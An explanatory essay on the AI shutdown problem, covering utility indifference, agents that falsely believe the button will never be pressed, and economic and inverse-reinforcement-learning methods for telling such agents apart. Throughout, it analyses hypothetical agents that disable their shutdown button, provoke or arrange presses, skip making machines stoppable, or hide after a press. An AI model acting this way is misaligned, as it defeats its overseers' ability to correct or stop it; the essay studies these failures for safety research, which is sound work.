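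A constant reward can fail if the agent can affect the event. In the button example, first suppose that the chance of a press is 0.3 whatever the agent does. The agent can work in a way worth 10 or a way worth 9 if the button isn't pressed, and it receives c if the button is pressed. The expected rewards are 7 + 0.3c and 6.3 + 0.3c, so the agent prefers the better way of working at any value of c, as a false-belief agent would.

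If the agent can disable the button, it compares 7 + 0.3c with 9 instead, and leaves the button alone only if c is above about 6.7. If c is too high, the agent has a reason to provoke a press, as it did when shutdown had a fixed value. The term f avoids both failures by adding an amount of utility that depends on the agent's action, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

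### Exchanging odds for stakes

Making an agent act as if an event were impossible is an extreme way to change its apparent beliefs. Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* shows how to change them by any amount. A designer might want an AI system to act as if an event X were more likely than the system thinks. Giving the system a false belief would be dangerous, partly because the belief might not last. The designer can instead leave the system's beliefs unchanged and increase what is at stake for it if X happens.

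For example, suppose X has a probability of 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4. One action, α, is 3 units better than another, ω, if X happens and 1 unit worse if it does not. The expected advantage of α is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the agent chooses ω. There are two ways to make it choose α:

- Double the odds of X to 1 to 2, so that its probability is 1/3. The advantage of α is then 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3.
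- Keep the probability at 0.2 but double every utility in the worlds where X happens. The advantage is then 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

The second figure is 1.2 times the first. This ratio is the same for every pair of actions, so the two changes always lead to the same choices. Multiplying the utilities by zero instead of two makes every outcome equally good if X happens, which is the effective disbelief of Theorem 13.

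This assumes that the agent cannot affect the probability of X. Suppose the designer adds 100 to the utility of every outcome, which by itself does not change the agent's behavior, and then doubles the utilities in the X worlds. Those worlds gain an extra 100 relative to the others, so an agent that could bring about X would have a much stronger incentive to do so. The designer can add a correction that makes the agent expect the same utility with X as without it. But calculating that correction requires the agent's own probabilities for everything else that might happen, so the designer cannot set it from outside by multiplying the utilities.

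The correction also has to change with events. In one of Armstrong's examples, X is the result of a coin flip, and the agent is indifferent to it at first. The agent starts to care how the coin lands when somebody it dislikes bets on the flip. For the same reason, the full version of Soares and colleagues' construction needs a bonus and a deduction for every sequence of actions and observations that might come before a press.

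A reply under Armstrong's post is about when this kind of exchange is possible. In its setup, an agent has a prior probability for each possible world, sees a piece of evidence, and then chooses between two actions. Multiplying each world's prior probability by the first action's expected utility minus the second's in that world gives a vector with one number per world. This vector determines what the agent will do after any evidence, because the agent weights each number by how likely the evidence was in that world, adds them up, and takes the first action if the sum is positive.

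The two cooks from the previous section illustrate this when they choose between breaking the egg into the bowl and throwing it away. For the first cook, the advantage of using the bowl, weighted by probability, is 0.8 × (10 − 7) = 2.4 if the egg is good and 0.2 × (0 − 8) = −1.6 if it is rotten. The second cook, who thinks the two states equally likely, gets the same values from 0.5 × (16 − 11.2) = 2.4 and 0.5 × (0 − 3.2) = −1.6. The sum is 0.8 for both, so both use the bowl. If they notice a smell that is twice as likely to come from a rotten egg, the sum becomes 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8 and both throw the egg away.

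To replace one prior with another, an analyst must rescale the utility differences so that the vector stays the same. The new prior must give some probability to every world where the vector's entry is not zero, and the utilities must be flexible enough to produce the required difference in each world. The reply's own algebra suggests that having more worlds than outcomes makes the second condition harder to meet, though the reply cites this imbalance as a reason to expect enough flexibility in most practical cases. With three worlds and two outcomes, for example, the analyst can adjust only one utility difference, which is not generally enough to produce three numbers. State-dependent utility always gives enough flexibility, because it lets an outcome have a different value in each world.

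A change in beliefs often can't reproduce the effect of a change in values. A third cook who enjoyed ruining omelets might prefer to break a rotten egg into the bowl. The first cook has the opposite preference, and since a probability cannot be negative, no change in how likely that cook thinks rotten eggs are could turn −1.6 into a positive number. Similarly, if the agent with the button would rather keep running after a press, no belief about how likely a press is can make it act as if it would rather stop. But if the agent gives a press zero probability, the number for that world is zero whatever its preferences there, so an agent that is certain the button won't be pressed can act just like one that is completely indifferent to what happens after a press.

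### Pressing the button after bad luck

An agent that acts as if the button will never be pressed behaves strangely when it can decide what causes a press. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that gives the agent a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. Since 10 is greater than 5, the agent builds the arm.

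The indifferent agent knows that the coin is fair and expects tails half the time. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the compensating term gives the agent 10, the same as it would get from heads. The false-belief agent builds the same arm for a different reason. It is certain that the button will not be pressed, and with the arm in place tails would cause a press, so it concludes that the coin will land heads. Either agent would sacrifice up to 5 units to have the arm, even though the arm does not affect the coin.

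The same reasoning would lead the agent to take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. It would also remove an arm set to press the button if the coin landed heads. In a more realistic setting, if the programmers planned to shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it would have a reason to change their minds. If it could not reach its own button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck so that the programmers would press it. The construction therefore violates the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press, although the agent will never give up anything just to change the chance of a press. Thorstad does not require agents to avoid causing their own shutdown, since it may be good for them to encourage shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. The agent with the coin, however, would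 cause its own shutdown merely because it was unlucky.

The problem also arises when the agent treats a press as possible. The reference site Arbital discusses an agent that gives fixed weights to the cases where the button is and isn't pressed, as if a press always had a 25% chance. This agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost. It would then act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. Similarly, it might commit itself to pressing the button if an approaching asteroid struck, and act as if this made a strike less likely.

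An agent that merely thought the button was broken would not build the arm. It would expect the arm to press the button half the time, with no effect, and would still get nothing when the coin landed tails. Armstrong's *Indifference utility functions* gives a formula that produces this kind of behavior. It allows for a small chance that someone presses the button but the switch to the shutdown utility fails. The compensation is then the normal utility the agent expects given a press that fails, minus the shutdown utility it expects given a press that works. With the arm in place, a press means that the coin has landed tails, so the normal utility after a failed press is 0. Building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent would not build it if doing so used up any utility. In the earlier example, this agent would still leave the button alone, for a utility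 of 10 rather than 9, if a failed press let it finish its work. Before a press, both versions of the agent act as if they held a false belief, one that the button will never be pressed and the other that it does not work. Offering an agent the chance to build the arm could show which version it is.

Soares and colleagues suggested another way to avoid the problem: the agent could reason about what would happen if something intervened to set the button's state. Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, which *Human Control* calls *causal indifference*, takes this approach. The agent adds together two expected utilities, its normal utility if an intervention prevented a press and its shutdown utility if an intervention ensured one. An intervention that prevents the press leaves the coin fair, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

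### Machines that nobody can stop

The other main drawback appears when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It can program the machines to halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but writing that code takes a little time.

Suppose the work is worth 10 if the agent builds machines that cannot stop, and 9.99 if it takes the extra step of making them stoppable. If the programmers press the button, the shutdown utility is −1,000 with unstoppable machines and 0 with stoppable ones. After a press, the indifferent agent adds a correction, f, to the shutdown utility. With unstoppable machines, f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 even after a press. With stoppable machines, f is 9.99 − 0 = 9.99, so it expects 0 + 9.99 = 9.99. The agent therefore skips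 the step.

By Theorem 6, this happens however small the saving and however large the loss after a press. Arbital describes the general problem as putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. Because f subtracts the expected shutdown utility, anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the compensation. An agent that can rewrite its own code has no incentive to keep its shutdown function, for the same reason it has none to make the machines stoppable.

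This weakens the guarantee in Theorem 3. After a press, the agent maximizes the shutdown utility, but by then even its best option may score poorly. *Human Control* proves that utility indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions only if several conditions hold. One is that the agent must still be able to obey after taking any first action that looks best given no press. Another is that the human overseer must remain well enough informed to ask for a shutdown when one is needed.

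Soares and colleagues note that other formulas can share this flaw. An agent that had only the normal utility and expected no press would also skip the step, so any agent that acts exactly like it before a press must skip it too. Such an agent cannot give up any normal utility to keep its machines stoppable. Causal indifference drops the exact match. With equal weight on the two cases, the unstoppable machines are worth 10 − 1,000 = −990 and the stoppable ones 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, so the agent writes the extra code. *Human Control* finds that this approach needs weaker conditions, since it is enough that some obedient policy exists, but also gives an example in which a causally indifferent agent fails to follow instructions.

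### Where the two agents may part

Theorem 13 is a special case of the general theorem that choices cannot separate probabilities from state-dependent values. It involves both of Baccelli's kinds of null event. The event is conatively null for the agent that receives a constant reward, because that agent does not care what happens in it, and cognitively null for the agent that thinks it is impossible.

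For the indifferent agent with a button, a press is conatively null in one respect. Before a press, making shutdown go better or worse does not change the agent's first action, because the compensation term f cancels the difference. But f depends on the first action and on the agent's own expectations, so the pressed branch does not have a fixed value as it does in Theorem 13. The agent can also influence whether a press happens, which Savage's framework does not allow. After a press, the agent cares about what follows.

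The two agents may therefore behave differently once the button is pressed. The indifferent agent now ranks its options by the shutdown utility, so it shuts down if it still can. The false-belief agent has just seen something it thought impossible. Bayes' rule does not determine what it should believe next, because applying the rule would mean dividing by a probability of zero. But the agent still has only the normal utility, so it has no reason to stop if it could achieve more by carrying on.

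The two agents may also differ before any press, if the false-belief agent learns that the chance of a press is 0.3. It would then act like the plain agent in the table and disable the button, because disabling it has an expected utility of 9 and leaving it alone has 7. The indifferent agent already knew the chance and would still leave the button alone.

However, some agents overlook interruptions because they never learn about them. One example, discussed on Arbital, comes from Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's study of Q-learning, a common method by which a program learns from rewards. A Q-learner estimates the value of each situation by assuming that it will take the best available action next. If an operator repeatedly forces it to do something else, it learns that the forced action brings little reward, but it does not learn to avoid the situations where the operator steps in. A program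 using another method, Sarsa, learns from the actions it actually takes, so it can learn to avoid those situations unless designers modify the method. A Q-learner could go through any number of interruptions without starting to resist them, but that would not show that it was indifferent in Soares and colleagues' sense. According to Arbital, more general agents would probably not overlook interruptions in this way, because they would understand how being switched off affects their goals.

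## What richer choices can recover

The theorem that choices fix only the product of probability and value applies to an agent that makes all its choices with the same beliefs. If the agent's beliefs differ between choices, an analyst has less freedom to substitute other probabilities, because the same utilities have to fit all the choices. Several economists have used this kind of variation to recover, from choices alone, beliefs and values separately.

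There are practical reasons to separate people's probabilities from their utilities. Drèze mentions the common view that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, which requires telling the two apart. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, describes a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should have them redesigned, but if people think that only reckless drivers have accidents, it should run an information campaign.

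None of these economists writes about shutdown buttons. Applying their methods to an indifferent agent requires combining them with the theorems of Soares and colleagues, and the conclusions go beyond what either group claims.

### Letting the agent influence the event

Drèze's example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and hears that a storm is building over the Atlantic. The storm may miss him, cause minor damage, or break his mast. A decision theorist offers him bets on these three states and, as usual, learns only the products of probability and utility. But the sailor can also take on a volunteer crew, which would make him less likely to lose the mast in a storm.

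To see how this helps, suppose that the storm is sure to hit him. If he sails alone, he thinks minor damage and a broken mast are equally likely. With a crew, he puts the chances at 0.8 and 0.2. A dollar is worth one unit of utility to him after minor damage and two after losing the mast, when he has repairs to pay for. The theorist looks for a package of payments that is worth the same to him with or without the crew. One such package pays $200 after minor damage and $100 after a broken mast:

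- alone: 0.5 × 200 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 × 2 = 200
- with a crew: 0.8 × 200 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 × 2 = 200

If the payments had any ratio other than two to one, the crew would change what the package was worth. A dollar is therefore worth twice as much to him after he loses the mast. His ordinary bets when sailing alone give the products of probability and the value of a dollar, which are in the ratio 1 to 2. Dividing these by the values of a dollar shows that he considers the two outcomes equally likely.

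The theorist cannot find this package by asking whether the sailor wants a crew, since the sailor may dislike company or want to save his mast. Drèze solves this with two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the sailor sails alone with the package or with a crew and no package. In the second, it decides whether he sails alone without the package or with a crew and the package. Both lotteries give him a crew half the time, so his feelings about the crew cancel out. If he is indifferent between the lotteries, the package is worth as much to him alone as with a crew.

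The method assumes that the crew changes how likely each state is but not what money is worth in that state. It also needs at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The sailor faces three possible states but has only two ways to sail, and a crew cannot make the storm miss him, so his choice of crew is not enough by itself. Drèze concedes that the full condition will probably fail in most situations.

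Drèze had worked on this approach since the 1950s, and in 1961 he wrote that an event's subjective probability "can be defined precisely only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, agrees that influence can be enough but disputes that it is necessary. If the probabilities vary from act to act, an analyst who substitutes different ones will usually have to let the utility of the same outcome in the same state depend on which act produced it. Ruling out such utilities can block the substitution. But the argument requires only that the probabilities vary with the act. They also vary for people who have no influence over the outcome but are unsure which probabilities to use and judge each bet by its worst case. For an agent that has a single set of probabilities, maximizes expected utility and cannot influence the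 state, Baccelli thinks that choices among acts still reveal nothing about which of the possible states is more likely.

Mononen found counterexamples to Baccelli's formal result and to a theorem that Drèze published in 1987. In one counterexample, an agent can set the probability of a state anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Even the worst outcome in that state is at least as good as the best outcome in the other state, so the agent always has reason to choose 1/2. Its bets then look just like those of an agent with no influence over the probability. Influence helps the observer only if the agent uses it differently for different bets.

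An agent with a shutdown button has a lot of influence. In the earlier example, its work was worth 10 if it left the button alone, with a 0.3 chance of a press, and 9 if it disabled the button. Suppose the package is 2 extra units of normal utility if no press comes. One of the two lotteries pairs the package with leaving the button alone, and the other pairs it with disabling the button.

| Agent | Package if it leaves the button alone | Package if it disables the button |
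|---|---|---|
| Plain | ½ × 8.4 + ½ × 9 = 8.7 | ½ × 7 + ½ × 11 = 9 |
| Indifferent | ½ × 12 + ½ × 9 = 10.5 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 11 = 10.5 |

The plain agent prefers the second lottery because it is more likely to collect the 2 units with the button disabled. The indifferent agent values the package at 2 in both cases, and it would also be indifferent between the lotteries for a package of 5 or 500. The sailor's indifference was informative because only certain packages produced it. This agent is indifferent whatever the package, so we can't infer its beliefs from the test, and an agent that is certain the button won't be pressed gives the same answers.

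### Giving the agent new information

New evidence also changes probabilities, but it does not always help. The wife who gave her husband's recovery a probability of 0.5 and the woman who gave it 0.75 would both pay $90 for the same ticket after a favorable scan, but they would disagree about how likely that scan was. Suppose a favorable result has a probability of 0.6 if he will recover and 0.2 if he will not. The wife then gives a favorable scan a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the other woman gives it 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

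A bet on the scan would not expose the disagreement, because both women would pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the scan is favorable. A favorable scan tends to go with recovery, when the wife values money more, so the observer needs another source to learn how likely she thinks a favorable scan is. If she puts that probability at 0.4, her probability of recovery must be 0.5.

Drèze takes such probabilities from official sources. The sailor can wait for tomorrow's forecast of whether the storm is heading west, away from his route, or north, across it. He accepts the weather office's estimate that the two forecasts are equally likely. Suppose he is indifferent between receiving $150 if the forecast is west and $100 if it is north. Then $150 is worth as much to him on a safe crossing as $100 is, on average, in a storm. His choice of crew similarly links the value of money after minor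 damage to its value after a broken mast. With both links, the theorist can work out the sailor's probabilities for all three states.

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, shows that an analyst can instead recover beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two information treatments, provided one is strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst already knows how the signals relate to the states, one treatment is enough. Tsakas explains that Lu's method uses the frequencies of choices in place of the probabilities of signals.

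In a simplified example, a loan officer sees a reference for each applicant. References are favorable for 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The officer approves 60% of applicants, apparently those with favorable references. If p is the probability that a typical applicant would repay, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6, so p is 0.5. This is the officer's own belief only if the officer expects favorable references as often as they actually arrive.

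The officer's values then become easier to infer. A favorable reference raises the probability of repayment to 0.75 and an unfavorable one lowers it to 0.125. Since the officer approves in the first case and refuses in the second, a default must be between 1/7 and 3 times as bad for the officer as a repayment is good. According to UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data*, Lu's method can help distinguish taste-based discrimination, such as an employer turning people away out of dislike, from another common form, such as turning them away because of beliefs about their work.

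Lu's method needs many independent cases, and Tsakas points out that a single election or one man's recovery doesn't provide them. An AI system that works through thousands of sessions could. If each session contained some clue about whether the programmers were about to press the button, a plain agent would disable the button whenever the clue raised the chance of a press above 0.1, so how often it disabled the button would vary with the clues. The indifferent agent would leave the button alone every time. Its choices would change only if a clue also gave information about how well its work would go without a press.

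### Betting on something related

Tsakas's own method needs neither influence nor repetition. Suppose the paralyzed husband is in a trial of a new drug. His wife knows he had a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo, but not which one he got. The economist offers her bets on which he got, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he stays paralyzed. Within each group of bets, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so her answers cannot be distorted even if the value of money to her depends on his health.

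Suppose her bets show that she would put the probability that he received the drug at 0.8 if he recovered and 0.4 if he did not. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to 0.5, the known probability that he received the drug. If w is her probability that he recovers, then 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.5, so w is 0.25. That figure allows for the chance that he received the drug, so to find what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial, the economist considers only the placebo cases. The probability that he received the placebo and recovered is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the probability that he received the placebo is 0.5, so she gives him a 0.05 / 0.5 = 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

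Tsakas calls the treatment a *proxy* for recovery. A proxy must meet four conditions:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she does not care which treatment he had. A drug with side effects might fail this condition.
- Some event involving the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the stated probability of the proxy, here 50%.
- The proxy gives enough information about the state. With only two states, this just means that she thinks the drug affects his chances.

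Bets can check the last condition if the first one holds, but no bets among acts can check the first three. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in economics. To measure the effect of one thing on another, economists look for a third variable that influences the outcome only through the suspected cause. They can't test this assumption, but they can choose the variable that makes it most believable. Similarly, it is easier to believe that the wife does not care which pill her husband took, given how he is now, than that his recovery makes no difference to what money is worth to her.

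If no suitable proxy exists, the economist can create one. Tsakas suggests asking a group of experts whether the husband will recover and putting a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no. The economist then adds some meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball. The wife learns its color and what share of the balls of that color came from experts. She then bets on whether the drawn ball came from an expert. She doesn't have to trust the experts to any particular degree, as long as she thinks their predictions carry some information.

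To build a proxy for the shutdown button, the programmers could toss a fair coin to choose between a strict supervisor, who has a 0.5 chance of pressing it, and a lenient one, who has a 0.1 chance. The overall chance of a press is then 0.3. The strict supervisor is on duty in 5/6 of the cases with a press and 5/14 of the cases without one. If an agent's bets revealed both of these fractions, they would also reveal how likely it thinks a press is, because the weighted average of the fractions equals the coin's 0.5 only if the chance of a press is 0.3.

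The indifferent agent reveals only one of these numbers. Its compensating term cancels anything the agent might win or lose after a press, so the agent has no reason to bet carefully on that case. Tsakas's main proof assumes no null events, and a footnote adapts the method by leaving them out. Here, leaving out the press would leave only 5/14, or about 0.36, which cannot average to 0.5 by itself.

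This mismatch shows that the indifferent agent thinks a press is possible, provided it accepts that the coin is fair. An agent that accepted the coin was fair but was sure nobody would press the button would pay up to 0.5 for a ticket that paid 1 unit of normal utility if the strict supervisor was on duty. The indifferent agent would pay only about 0.36, because it values the ticket as if no press will come. For this agent, the probability that the strict supervisor is on duty is 5/14 if no press comes and 1/2 overall. Even if the strict supervisor were responsible for every press, the agent would have to give a press a probability of at least 2/9 to account for the difference.

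A proxy can therefore put a lower limit on the indifferent agent's belief, which its treatment of the button never does, but only if the agent accepts the coin's stated odds. The false-belief agent in Soares and colleagues' theorem has adjusted all its other beliefs to fit its certainty that no press will come, so it thinks the strict supervisor is on duty with probability 5/14 and would pay the same 0.36. The proxy can expose an isolated false belief, but not if the agent's beliefs about everything related to the button have changed to fit it.

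### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

Some people have no single probability for an event. Suppose the wife considers any probability of recovery from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, and judges each bet by the probability in that range that makes it look worst. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*. As before, a dollar is worth three units to her if her husband recovers and one if he does not. Recovery itself is worth another 300 units, an unrealistically low figure that keeps the numbers small.

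The economist offers her packages that pay something in both states. If a package leaves her better off when he recovers, the worst probability of recovery is 0.4. An extra dollar then adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units if he recovers and 0.6 if he stays paralyzed, so she would give up $2 if he stays paralyzed to gain $1 if he recovers. If a package leaves her better off when he stays paralyzed, the worst probability of recovery is 0.6. An extra dollar then adds 1.8 units if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralyzed, so she would give up $4.50 for the same $1 gain.

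The economist can try different packages to find where her exchange rate jumps. It jumps at packages that leave her equally well off in both states, such as one that pays $100 if he recovers and $600 if he does not, or one that pays $200 and $900. Each extra $100 if he recovers takes an extra $300 if he does not to keep her equally well off in both states, so a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. Dividing the two exchange rates by three gives odds of recovery of 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, or probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

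Mononen proves that this works for a large family of decision rules if the agent is uncertain enough about the probabilities of all the states that affect its choices. An expected-utility maximizer has just one set of probabilities, so its exchange rate has no jumps for the method to detect. Mononen calls this a "knife-edge case". Baccelli is more cautious about what the method recovers. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 may reflect the wife's dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs, so even if the numbers are unique, they may not measure her beliefs alone.

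The indifferent agent is designed to maximize expected utility, and changing that would not help much. If it considered every probability of a button press from 0.1 to 0.9 reasonable and judged each action by its lowest expected utility over that range, leaving the button alone would still be worth 10, because it is worth 10 at each of those probabilities.

### Why exact indifference is so hard to detect

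The wife's bets give an observer one equation with two unknowns, and the economists' remedies supply a second equation. The indifferent agent's decisions about its button do not give the observer even the first equation, because the probability of a press cancels out of the agent's calculation. Like the false-belief agent, it will not give up anything to change that probability.

This depends on the compensation being exactly right. Suppose the designers set it 1 unit too low, so the agent expects 10 without a press and 9 with one. At a 0.3 chance of a press, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so the agent would give up to 0.3 units to disable the button. This amount is the agent's probability of a press multiplied by the size of the error, so the observer faces the wife's problem again, which the remedies can sometimes solve.

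The false belief must also be exact. Suppose an agent has only the normal utility and gives a press a probability of 0.001. It expects 9.99 units from leaving the button alone, so it would not give up 1 unit to disable the button, but it would give up 0.005. An observer could distinguish this agent from an indifferent one by lowering the amount until it accepted, because an indifferent agent would refuse to give up any amount above zero.

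### Changing the evidence about the button

The observer can give the agent reasons to expect a press instead of reducing the utility it loses by disabling the button. Suppose again that disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit, so that an agent with only the normal utility disables it when the chance of a press is above 0.1. The agent receives a series of independent messages, each 50 times as likely if the programmers will press the button as if they won't. The table shows the probability the agent assigns to a press and what the agent does.

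| Agent | Before any message | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, starts at 1 in 1,000 | 0.001, leaves it | 0.05, leaves it | 0.71, disables it | 0.99, disables it |
| Normal utility, starts at 1 in a million | 0.000001, leaves it | 0.00005, leaves it | 0.0025, leaves it | 0.11, disables it |
| Normal utility, starts at exactly zero | 0, leaves it | 0, leaves it | 0, leaves it | 0, leaves it |
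| Indifferent, starts at 1 in 1,000 | 0.001, leaves it | 0.05, leaves it | 0.71, leaves it | 0.99, leaves it |

The agent in the first row and the indifferent agent have the same beliefs throughout but act differently after two messages. The agent in the third row is *dogmatic* because no amount of evidence can raise its probability of zero. It acts like the indifferent agent for as long as the messages continue, so the observer cannot tell which of them is updating its beliefs on the evidence.

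If an agent disables the button after the messages, it is not exactly indifferent. If it leaves the button alone, the observer can rule out some beliefs but not all. For example, an agent with only the normal utility that leaves the button alone after two messages must have started with a probability below about 1 in 22,500. This assumes that the agent believes the messages and interprets them as the observer does. An agent that suspected a test might ignore them, and would then look indifferent even though it was only unconvinced. Strict dogmatism may be rare outside theory, and experiments are needed to find out how firmly training can fix a belief in a real model.

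### Pressing the button

After a press, the indifferent agent shuts down if it still can. An agent that had only the normal utility and had thought a press very unlikely would learn that one had happened, and would carry on working if it could achieve more that way.

The theory does not determine what a dogmatic agent would do. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes only one more action after the press, and nothing is uncertain by then, so an agent with only the normal utility would choose whatever that utility ranks highest. In a longer task, the agent would need new beliefs about what happens next, and Bayes' rule cannot supply them. It might decide that the signal was faulty and keep working. It might expect the programmers to press again, and hide. Or it might conclude that it could achieve nothing more, and stop.

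An agent that understands the signal, is able to stop, and carries on anyway is not indifferent in Soares and colleagues' sense. Stopping is weaker evidence, because an agent with only the normal utility might also stop if its work was finished or if it expected resistance to fail. Stopping also doesn't show how likely the agent thought it was that the button would be pressed, since an indifferent agent shuts down the same way whether or not it expected this. Pressing the button is also a risky way to learn that an agent objects to shutdown, because by then the agent may be able to resist.

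| Remedy | Main assumption | Verdict for an indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent influence the event (Drèze) | Influence changes how likely the states are, but not what outcomes are worth in them | Reveals nothing, because the agent is indifferent between the lotteries for every package |
| A forecast with known odds (Drèze) | The agent accepts the stated odds | Reveals nothing from bets on a press, because the agent ignores payments after one |
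| Frequencies of many choices (Lu) | Signals arrive as often as the agent expects | Reveals nothing, because its treatment of the button never varies with the chance of a press |
| Bets on a proxy (Tsakas) | The agent accepts the proxy's odds and, given the state, does not care about the proxy | Can put a lower limit on its belief, but cannot rule out an agent whose other beliefs fit a false one |
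| Departures from expected utility (Mononen) | The agent is uncertain about the probability of every state that affects its choices | Does not apply, because the agent maximizes expected utility |
| Changing the evidence about the button | The agent believes the evidence | Can refute indifference, but cannot tell it from dogmatic false belief |
| Pressing the button | The agent understands the signal and could either stop or carry on | Can refute indifference, but does not show what the agent believed beforehand |

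## Learning preferences from an agent that permits shutdown

An economist with a proxy or a pair of lotteries can design the choices an agent faces, but an observer often has only a record of what the agent did. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer an agent's goals from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step it takes, and learns a policy that earns a high total. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the examples of a psychologist studying what motivates a mouse and a marketer watching visitors to a website.

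Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behavior in 2000, pointed out that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same policy. A reward that is the same for every action fits any policy, because it makes no action better than another. An agent that never touches its off switch might therefore have no preferences.

### Rewards that leave behavior unchanged

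Most of the theory uses a *Markov decision process*. The agent is in one of several states, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a discount factor γ. Researchers often assume that the agent is slightly random, so that it takes every action some of the time but takes better ones more often. The observer can then use the frequencies to estimate how much better one action is than another.

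Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits such an agent. Write π(a|s) for the probability that it takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) for the probability that this leads to state s′, and λ for how random it is. Now pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

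f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. The policy does not determine v. With n states and k actions, the observer has n × k rewards to find, but the frequencies add up to 1 in each state, so they give only n × (k − 1) independent numbers and leave one number per state undetermined.

Changing v in this way is called *potential shaping*. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent always leaves a corridor one step after entering it. If we add 9 to its reward for entering and subtract 10 for leaving, its total on entering stays the same, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 9. Its behavior will therefore never show whether it likes the corridor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

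Analysts can get a single reward by adding one restriction per state, much as Savage got a single probability by holding utility constant across states. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), every policy that takes every action with positive probability has some reward that fits it in this model. The method therefore returns a reward even if the agent does not choose in the way the model assumes, and that reward may not be the agent's own.

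In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found a further ambiguity that arises when the reward depends on the state an action leads to. Only the average reward over the possible next states affects what the agent does. Suppose an action leads to a press of the shutdown button with probability 0.3. The table shows three rewards that produce the same behavior, and what their averages become if the probability rises to 0.6.

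| Reward if no press | Reward if press | Average at 0.3 | Average at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 21 | 7 | 13 |

The first agent loses everything if someone presses the button, and the third does best when someone does, but at 0.3 an observer can't tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues proved that a slightly random agent's policy determines its reward except for potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. They also proved that wherever the probabilities change, a reward that fitted perfectly before can have any average under the new ones.

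*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) strengthened the result. Even if the probabilities change only slightly, and in only one state, the rewards that fit the old data include two that are as far apart as possible on a measure of how differently they rank policies in the new environment. This is a worst case, and a learning algorithm might still pick a good reward, but not because of the data. The redistribution also disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action.

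An agent that always takes the best action may never enter some states, so a record of its behavior constrains its reward function even less. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make the states worth entering. If an agent has never disabled its shutdown button and nobody has pressed it, the record includes neither situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar limit for slightly random agents, whose behavior determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to events that have zero probability under the observed policy.

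### Assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct

In these theorems, T describes both how the environment works and what the agent expects. Cao and colleagues estimate T by counting how often each action led to each state, then put the result into the formula for the agent's reward. They don't have to separate the agent's probabilities from its values, because they assume its probabilities are correct. If the agent's expectations are wrong, the formula treats the error as part of its reward.

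The earlier agent leaves its button alone when the chance of a press is 0.3. An analyst who assumes that it knows this chance and maximizes ordinary expected utility will conclude that it values shutting down at about 6.7 or more. But if the agent has only the normal utility and leaves the button alone because it wrongly expects no press, shutting down is worth 0 to it.

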